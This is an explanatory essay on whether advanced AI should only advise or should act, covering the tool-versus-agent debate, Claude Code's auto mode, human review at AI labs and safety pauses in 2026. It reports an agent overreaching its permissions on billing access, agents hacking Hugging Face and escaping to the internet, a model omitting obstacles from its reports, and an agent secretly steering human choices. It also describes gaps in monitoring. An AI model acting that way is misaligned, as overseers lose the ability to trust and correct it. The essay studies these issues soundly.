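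Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared oracles with two kinds of AI that act. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, summarises the comparison. A "genie" carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" pursues long-range aims by itself. Oracles are easier to contain than genies, and an owner who has to confine a genie might as well ask it for blueprints instead of having it act.

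But Bostrom did not simply rank oracles as the safest, because an oracle could give enormous power to whoever asks the questions, and a genie can offer a preview of each action before taking it, which is close to having a person approve each action. He also thought that each kind could do much the same work as the others. For example, somebody could ask an oracle how to build a genie.

The value of a preview depends on what it leaves out. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. Anyone would reject the first, but a plan whose fatal flaw is missing from the preview is much harder to reject. Grace argues that a preview helps mainly when the AI can tell that a detail might bother people but not whether it will. If it can't tell that the detail matters, it has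 no reason to mention it.

### The economic argument for agents

The standard reply to Karnofsky is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. It makes an economic argument and a technical one, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

The economic argument starts from users wanting results rather than advice. Drivers, for example, want to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute. Having a person approve each step also slows the whole process, and by Amdahl's law this delay matters more as the AI gets faster. Users may therefore accept an agent that is worse in other ways. Gwern adds that the people approving the steps may eventually make the results worse.

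His example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the programs' opening moves before the game.

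Human overrides that improve a program's decisions can make them worse once the program gets better. In a hypothetical example, a person overrides a program in 100 of 1,000 decisions. If the program was wrong in 60 of those 100, the overrides correct 60 decisions and spoil 40, a net gain of 20. If a better program was wrong in only 20 of the 100, the same overrides correct 20 and spoil 80, a net loss of 60. The team would then do better without the person, even if their time were free and they answered instantly.

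Whether human choices still help in a field is an empirical question. Chess players find out within hours who won, so they can easily tell when human choices stop helping. Breast screening doesn't seem to have reached that point, since one radiologist with AI found more cancers than the AI alone in the Stockholm trial.

Gwern draws his examples largely from trading, warfare and games, where speed or winning matters greatly. The Knight Capital accident also supports his argument less than it appears to. He finds it unsurprising because no high-frequency trading firm could put many people in the loop and stay profitable. But Knight's staff could have read the warning e-mails before the market opened, without slowing any trades.

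He concedes that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". That makes the argument hard to refute, because its supporters can say that any field still using human judgement is resisting the pressure. A more specific version would predict that people stop making the decisions wherever the AI does better alone, no law requires a person to decide, and rivals compete on speed or cost. Several fields that met all three conditions and still kept people in charge for decades would be strong evidence against that prediction.

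Even if the prediction is right about most markets, some advisory systems could survive. "Companies will build agents" would be true if only one company built one, so it does not imply that every advisory system will become an agent. Chess programs play each other without human help, and people use the same programs to analyse their own games. A hospital could likewise keep an advisory system while a trading firm runs agents. This would do little to reassure people who want a limit on every dangerous AI, because a single developer could break it.

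### Whether choosing actions makes AI more intelligent

Gwern argues on technical grounds that an AI which chooses its own actions will also be better at answering questions. He defines actions broadly to include choosing which part of an input to focus on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next.

Choosing examples can save a great deal of work. Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an AI must find that temperature to within about one degree. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can test at 500 degrees first, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and halve the range each time. Ten tests are enough, because

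$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

More generally, the number of tests needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in a simple problem like this grows with $1/\varepsilon$ if the tests are random, but only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the AI chooses them.

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, is a larger example. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to about professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions not found in the human games.

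Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, so its options include all of the tool's. If $T$ is the set of things a tool can do, $A$ is the larger set open to an agent, and $V(x)$ is the value of option $x$ to the user, then

$$\max_{x \in A} V(x) \ge \max_{x \in T} V(x)$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best option in each set, and an agent may not choose the best one. Suppose the agent ranks options by a score that differs slightly from what the user wants. Giving advice scores 10 and is worth 10 to the user. Acting alone scores 12 but is worth −100. The agent acts, and the user would have been 110 better off with the tool. Gwern's own version assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, which is a strong assumption if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

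A bigger gap in the argument is that most of these actions never need to reach the outside world. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside computers, and its developers could have trained it the same way and then used it only to suggest moves to a human player. The technical argument therefore counts against advisers that had no choices during training, but much less against systems trained as agents in a simulation and released as advisers.

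Some learning needs real-world data, such as the results of chemical experiments or the reactions of customers. Gwern cites YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It later adopted a method that also considers how a recommendation affects what the viewer does afterwards. The lead researcher called this "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years", and said it could lead users "toward a different state". The software has learned from how its suggestions affect people, even though it only suggests videos and the viewer does the clicking. A rule based only on who clicks would miss this.

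Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, has argued that most of an AI's ability comes from learning to predict a large, fixed body of data rather than from acting. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, went into learning to predict text, and that a light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a chatbot. If he is right, developers can limit an AI to giving advice without making it much less intelligent.

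The same figures suggest that turning a predictor into an agent is cheap. If training costs 100 million dollars and the adapter takes 0.1% of that, the adapter costs 100,000 dollars. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that companies will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. His estimate is out of date because developers now put far more computing into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Even a small share of the computing could supply a large share of a model's ability.

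Researchers could test the disagreement by training two systems on the same computing budget, letting only one choose its data and experiments, and then restricting both to answering questions. If the two did about equally well, and this held for larger models, the technical argument would fail.

However, an AI trained only to predict may still end up with goals. Gwern considered this danger mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate people pursuing their aims. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. The best evidence on this claim comes from the agents companies have built since 2022.

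### Advice to give the adviser more power

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle paper, thought that a tool AI might recommend turning itself into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking an AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner has. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner could use. For many goals, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent that pursues the goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

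Suppose a hospital asks an AI how to reduce waiting times. If the AI sends managers a list of recommendations every week, patients save 10,000 hours a year. If it controls the appointment system itself, it can fill each cancelled slot immediately and save them 14,000. An AI that compares only hours saved would recommend the second plan, even if it has no desire for power. The hospital can prevent this by subtracting a penalty for the loss of control. If that penalty is more than 4,000 hours a year, the AI will recommend the weekly list instead.

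That works only if the hospital notices what the plan does. Armstrong points out that a plan can turn the AI into an agent without an explicit instruction to do so. The plan might copy the AI's software into another system, or lead people to consult the AI so often and follow its advice so closely that the AI controls the outcome.

Critics replied in the comments that a tool does nothing by default, and that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that telling an AI to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He is right, but Google Maps is safe because it searches only among routes, and no route puts the software in charge of the car. His argument applies to advisers that search much more widely, including among changes to their own role.

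The argument also holds only if acting works better than advising and people accept the plan. Researchers could test part of the argument by giving an AI many planning tasks, some of which it could do better with wider permissions, and recording how often it asks for them. If capable systems seldom asked even when wider permissions would help, the argument would be much weaker. Armstrong called it "somewhat weaker" than an earlier argument he had made about a different kind of AI, and said the real question was how far his toy example generalises.

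People can also bring about the same result without any clever plan from the AI. One commenter asked how to stop people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Google's advertisers experienced something similar as the company moved from suggesting bids to setting them.

### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single general agent. He described it as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. To develop a drug, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third predict side effects. People would choose the disease and approve the trials, and none of the services would need a long-term goal.

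Gwern summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. But Drexler does not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

Bostrom had already objected in *Superintelligence* that a modern economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for all of them, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready. Drexler's answer is to automate the development of services as well, so that new ones appear as people need them.

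The harder problem is joining the services together. A person who has to carry each result from one service to the next limits how fast the work gets done, but if software does it, the collection can act without a person, even though each service has a narrow task. Whether Drexler is right depends partly on how often people have to step in and on whether a general agent would join the services more cheaply, both of which companies can measure.

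In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, a high-frequency trader wrote that trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use, but that their owners tightly restrict what they can do. He agreed that limiting AI to advice was too restrictive, but saw many options between an adviser and an AI with no restrictions. He expected autonomy to grow smoothly as systems proved capable and safe.

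The limits on automated orders described earlier support him. But another participant doubted that such limits would work in more complicated jobs, such as management. It is easy to tell a program not to buy more than 1 million dollars' worth of shares, but much harder to write a limit that stops an AI manager from treating staff unfairly and still lets it do the job.

Drexler and the trader both make a good case that AI can be useful without unlimited freedom to act, but neither makes a case for AI that only advises. A service may carry out its task without asking anyone, and a trading program may buy and sell all day within its limits.

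### Scientist AI

In 2025 the advisory proposal gained the support of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He and his colleagues set out a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Karnofsky had assumed that ordinary software has no goals, but Bengio and his colleagues could not, because models that learn to imitate or please people may pick up goals. They therefore want to train an AI to explain what it observes.

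The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. It should not settle on a single favourite theory. If $D$ is the data and $T$ stands for a theory, the probability that an action does harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid D) = \sum_T P(\text{harm} \mid T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a drug is harmless and a 10% chance that it injures half of the people who take it. The formula gives a patient a 5% risk of injury. An AI that relied only on the most likely theory would call the drug safe.

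*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and others, proposes a more cautious calculation. It uses a theory that is still plausible but predicts serious harm to set an upper limit on the true risk. In the drug example, that limit could be as high as 50%. The results are mainly mathematical and depend on the correct theory being among those the AI considers. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not demonstrate a Scientist AI as capable as the leading agents.

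Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Its non-profit status is supposed to protect it from market pressure. That may help its researchers resist turning their adviser into an agent, but customers could still prefer a rival's agent. Someone with access to a Scientist AI could also ask it which action would best achieve a goal and connect its answers to a program that carries them out.

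The 2025 paper urges developers and policymakers to choose the safer path but recognises that companies may build agents despite the risks. It also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for those agents. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if that chance was too high. However, if the system blocks actions without a person's decision, Scientist AI is no longer purely advisory, and its role is closer to that of fraud software that declines a card payment.

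A guardrail that can only refuse actions is less dangerous than an agent that can do anything. But as with card payments, a lower threshold for refusal stops more harm but also blocks more good actions, so a company that loses money on each delay has a reason to raise the threshold.

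## AI assistants and laboratory agents, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was an advisory system because it could only reply in text. A user who wanted a small program had to copy the code out of the chat, run it, and paste any error message back in.

OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic then gave their assistants tools. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use other companies' services, such as restaurant booking. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing.

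Agents for ordinary customers arrived in early 2025. In January OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for errands such as ordering groceries. OpenAI trained it to ask before it placed an order or sent an email. In February Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own computer. OpenAI released a similar agent, Codex, that spring.

Always-on agents keep working when the user is away. ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks in January 2025 and, that September, a feature called Pulse that researches topics overnight. By August 2026 the self-driving vehicle company Nuro was running research agents overnight in Claude Code and reviewing the finished work in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Requiring approval for each action suits this work badly, because an agent that needs permission overnight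 has to wait until somebody wakes up.

### Claude Code's default settings

At first, Claude Code by default asked the user before writing to any file or running any command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. If a task takes 60 such actions and the user needs ten seconds to notice and answer each request, Claude spends ten minutes waiting, and the user can't leave the desk.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British AI safety company Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". By Amdahl's law, removing that waiting would make a session up to five times faster. But Claude may also be waiting for a new task after finishing one, so approvals probably account for only part of the 80%.

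Users could also let Claude Code act without asking, and in February 2026 Anthropic studied how often they did. New users gave Claude full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study on a personal website. The same summary reports that experienced users also interrupted Claude more, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

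The two trends are consistent if experienced users were moving from approving each action to supervising the software as it worked. But they still let the great majority of the work run uninterrupted, and the data can't distinguish users who watched and were satisfied from those who weren't watching. The heaviest users may also have trusted the software more from the start.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, describes "a steady accumulation of trust". Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that people were giving Claude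 less freedom than it could already handle.

Anthropic introduced "auto mode" as a test in March 2026. It replaces the user's approval with an automated check that allows actions that look safe and blocks those that look risky. After a block, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. OpenAI described a similar arrangement for Codex in April, according to Pistillo and colleagues' references.

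At first Anthropic recommended using auto mode only in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. Five months later it made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, starting on 14 August. It recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Large business customers still had to choose auto mode, but Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

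Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code customers on those plans for the extra computing that the automated check uses. Customers who approved actions by hand still had to spend time doing so.

By then many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or turned off prompts for certain commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode could add a check for these users, but those who had carefully read every prompt lost that review unless they changed the setting back.

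The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. Claude Code supports this, since Anthropic changed its default approval setting on specific dates and published its reasons. But users could already turn off the earlier, stricter default. A developer that wants people to approve each action would have to make approval compulsory, and might then lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

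### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic based its decision partly on a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed.

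Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The automated check blocked it in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. This is the positive covariance described earlier, in which the system and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases.

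Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout. Manual approval was therefore least effective on long tasks, where it also interrupted people most.

These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product and gains if customers leave it running for longer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose and knew less about what a normal command looked like. A programmer whose own customer database was at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%, although it seems unlikely that many would reach 89% after 50 prompts. On the other hand, the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more suspicious than people at work.

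The experiment also measured only whether auto mode blocked the commands it should have, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not report how often auto mode stopped harmless work in the experiment. It did report that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were justified.

Anthropic's best-known statistic, that users approve 97% of permission prompts, is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99.9%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The fall from 17% to 5% is much better evidence that people stop reading.

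Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of single actions. Part of the gap is unrelated to safety, since people often reject a plan because they want something else. But a plan appears only once, while permission prompts may interrupt someone dozens of times, each with a line of code. People seem to use their attention better when they are asked a few large questions than when they are asked many small ones.

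A plan, like any preview, may leave out the harmful step. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the attempt, but someone could easily have approved a plan to "set up billing access" without expecting Claude to assign that role. Although Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode, it shows why approving a plan can't replace some check on the actions.

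Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users had all chosen their own mode and agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and an AI model graded the sessions.

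The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions. The system flags 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 (6.3%) contain a serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, of which 72 (2.4%) do. Auto mode has the lower percentage but slightly more serious harms per session overall. Without the number of flagged sessions in each mode, the comparison can't establish which is safer.

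The experiment is good evidence against relying on ordinary users to approve long series of technical commands. It doesn't test a smaller number of reviews by people with enough time and a reason to care. It also doesn't test having a person review only the actions that the check flags as doubtful, which is how card issuers and social media platforms have often used their reviewers.

### A software company that doubled its output

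Programmers traditionally review each other's code before it becomes part of a product. One programmer submits a proposed change, called a "pull request", and a colleague comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it. This review comes after the agent has written the code but before customers use it, so it could catch problems nobody noticed while the agent was working.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company where the volume of code grew faster than the number of reviewers. The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on its main AI coding tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January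 2024 and April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute only part of that increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

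Because the number of active developers also grew, the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company closed most of the gap with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
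| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed about 89, and 11 got no human review. When there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, people reviewed about 211, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold, to 99.

The extra reviews were mostly approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since some changes need no comment. But if reviewers only had time to discuss about three changes a month, the company got more approvals without much more scrutiny.

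It is less clear whether the code got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that these measures miss many defects, security problems and code that will be hard to maintain, which might take years to appear.

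After allowing for size, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes by the same developer in the same month. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes without human review. That shortened the wait, much as auto mode did at an earlier stage of the work.

The company had strong financial and cultural reasons to use AI, so other firms may see smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers. The effect of the target probably does generalise. The chief technology officer counted completed pull requests, and each one counted the same whether a colleague had studied the code for an hour or clicked "approve" in two seconds. Managers who looked only at the target would not have noticed the change in review. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding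 in advance which changes may skip human review.

### How much AI research AI systems do

AI companies use the same kinds of agents to develop new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Pistillo and colleagues divide this "handoff" into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They consider the handoff complete only when AI agents have the ability and the authority to do all three without people.

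The first part has gone furthest. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 5.7 workdays of work for each workday of human labour. Both figures measure quantity. If an agent writes 1,000 lines to do what a person would have done in 100, its share of the code goes up but the company gets no more done.

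Anthropic tried to measure the agents' role more directly in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. Two levels in between matter most:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
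- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the definition of "leads", which includes the phrase "while [a] human supervises".

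Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. A model might overrate its own contribution, and staff may write about agents more often as agents become fashionable. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

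An average can also hide the most important cases. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may be involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research. If Claude leads every task in one of a company's four equal research projects and none in the others, the index is 25%, the same as if Claude led a quarter of the tasks in each. But only the first case would allow a whole project to run with nobody closely directing any part of it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to publish the level for each type of task and to identify projects that AI leads throughout.

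Researchers disagree about how much all this speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubts this estimate and guesses that progress would already double if staff worked about five times as fast. In an independent assessment in November 2026, METR, which tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, with internal AI probably contributing. But Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence, according to Pistillo and colleagues, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

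Human review has become the slow step in writing code at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, with about 30,000 agents working at any one time. Reviewing a billion decisions at 30 seconds each would take 8.3 million hours, a month's work for roughly 48,000 full-time staff, so no company could run agents on this scale if a person had to approve every action.

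Anthropic uses two layers of automated monitoring instead. The first checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about 1 in 47,000. The second checks transcripts, the records of what agents did, for problems afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person, as Mint reports.

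People read about 1 in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. The system flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, and Pistillo and colleagues use that rate to infer a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. On that estimate, people read at most one transcript in a million. Pistillo and colleagues also infer from OpenAI's own reports that the company sent between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions to a person for review.

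Pistillo and colleagues overstate the case when they write in their summary that people "review less than 0.01% of internal AI agent activity". The figure covers only transcripts that reach a person through safety monitoring. Engineers also see agents' work when supervising a task, reading the code or using the results, and nobody has published how much they examine this way. The figure still matters, because an engineer who checks whether a program works may not notice that an agent did something forbidden along the way.

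Reading only 50 transcripts a week may also be reasonable. If the automated layers rank the cases well, those 50 may include nearly everything that matters. But people can't discover the software's ranking errors by reading only the cases it selects.

Human reviewers have had less scrutiny than the automated checks. Apollo has tested the automated checks on Claude Code and Codex, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step. Like Reid and colleagues, Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting known flaws, in this case to see how many get past both the automated checks and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures that screeners see.

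Apollo tests AI systems for these companies, so its researchers have some professional interest in recommending more outside testing. The idea is still reasonable, because it would show how often a serious problem gets through, which can't be determined from the number of transcripts.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run then took two and a half hours, long enough for an agent to carry out a great many actions. As at Knight Capital, noticing the problem took much less time than stopping it.

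A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to review at 50 a week. They accept that staff could work much faster in an emergency, but it's uncertain whether that would be fast enough. The company could also let software stop the agents automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far, but this would save time by leaving one more decision to software.

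### The decisions that people still make

The third part of the handoff has advanced the least. People still set the main research priorities, and senior staff decide whether to begin expensive training runs or release new models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says in its main text that "consequential go/no-go decisions still remain under human control". Its summary cites the 26% figure as evidence that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, but that figure measures tasks that people supervise.

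AI agents are also starting to make smaller research decisions themselves. In one recent Anthropic project, they designed every experiment and people did little except choose the direction. Picking the next experiment is a research decision, even if a person chose the question. The person can still stop the project, but after 200 experiments they may have only the agent's summary to judge it by.

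A person can also keep the formal right to decide while an agent largely determines the result. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial, published by Anthropic in 2026, in which each participant had help from an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, though they would have chosen it half the time anyway if there were two equally attractive options. Even so, the result suggests that a human expert's signature may be weak evidence that the expert made the choice.

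This problem is harder to avoid for a laboratory director than for a Claude Code user. A director deciding whether to release a model can't personally repeat thousands of tests, so relies on a summary. If AI agents ran the tests, analysed the results and wrote the summary, their role is still advisory, but the director may have no way of knowing whether they left out an important failure.

Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list the decisions it will never delegate, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the monitoring of agents. They also want companies to report any case where an agent makes one of these decisions anyway. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it hadn't said which ones.

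A list would be easy to publish and fairly easy to check, since a company can record who approved a release. It is harder to tell whether that person exercised any judgement. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in some of the proposals that decision-makers receive, but large decisions are rare. A company that makes ten a year and plants flaws in two of those proposals each year would need five years to collect ten results, and by then it would probably have replaced both the agents and the people being tested.

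## Whether an advice-only limit would hold for the first transformative AI

Nobody has yet tried to confine a transformative AI system to giving advice. But AI developers have promised to stop or slow down for safety, and events in 2026 tested several of those promises. Most were less restrictive than an advice-only limit would be, so they give some idea of how much a developer will sacrifice before it breaks such a commitment.

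### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and adopted more flexible commitments, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

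Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed in 2012 that very capable AI should only advise, was at Anthropic by then and supported the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Karnofsky considered the specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. Mowshowitz himself argues that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. A new pledge to keep AI advisory would therefore be harder to trust.

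OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 after accidents. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, but only for its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work continued. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It resumed both on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

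OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026: *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). But it released a cheaper model from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation.

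The replacement also had problems. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model more often left out obstacles when describing its finished work, and that in early tests it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass its rules. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusal settings and released it while still investigating the omissions.

On 30 November, nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced a pause of its own. It stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research.

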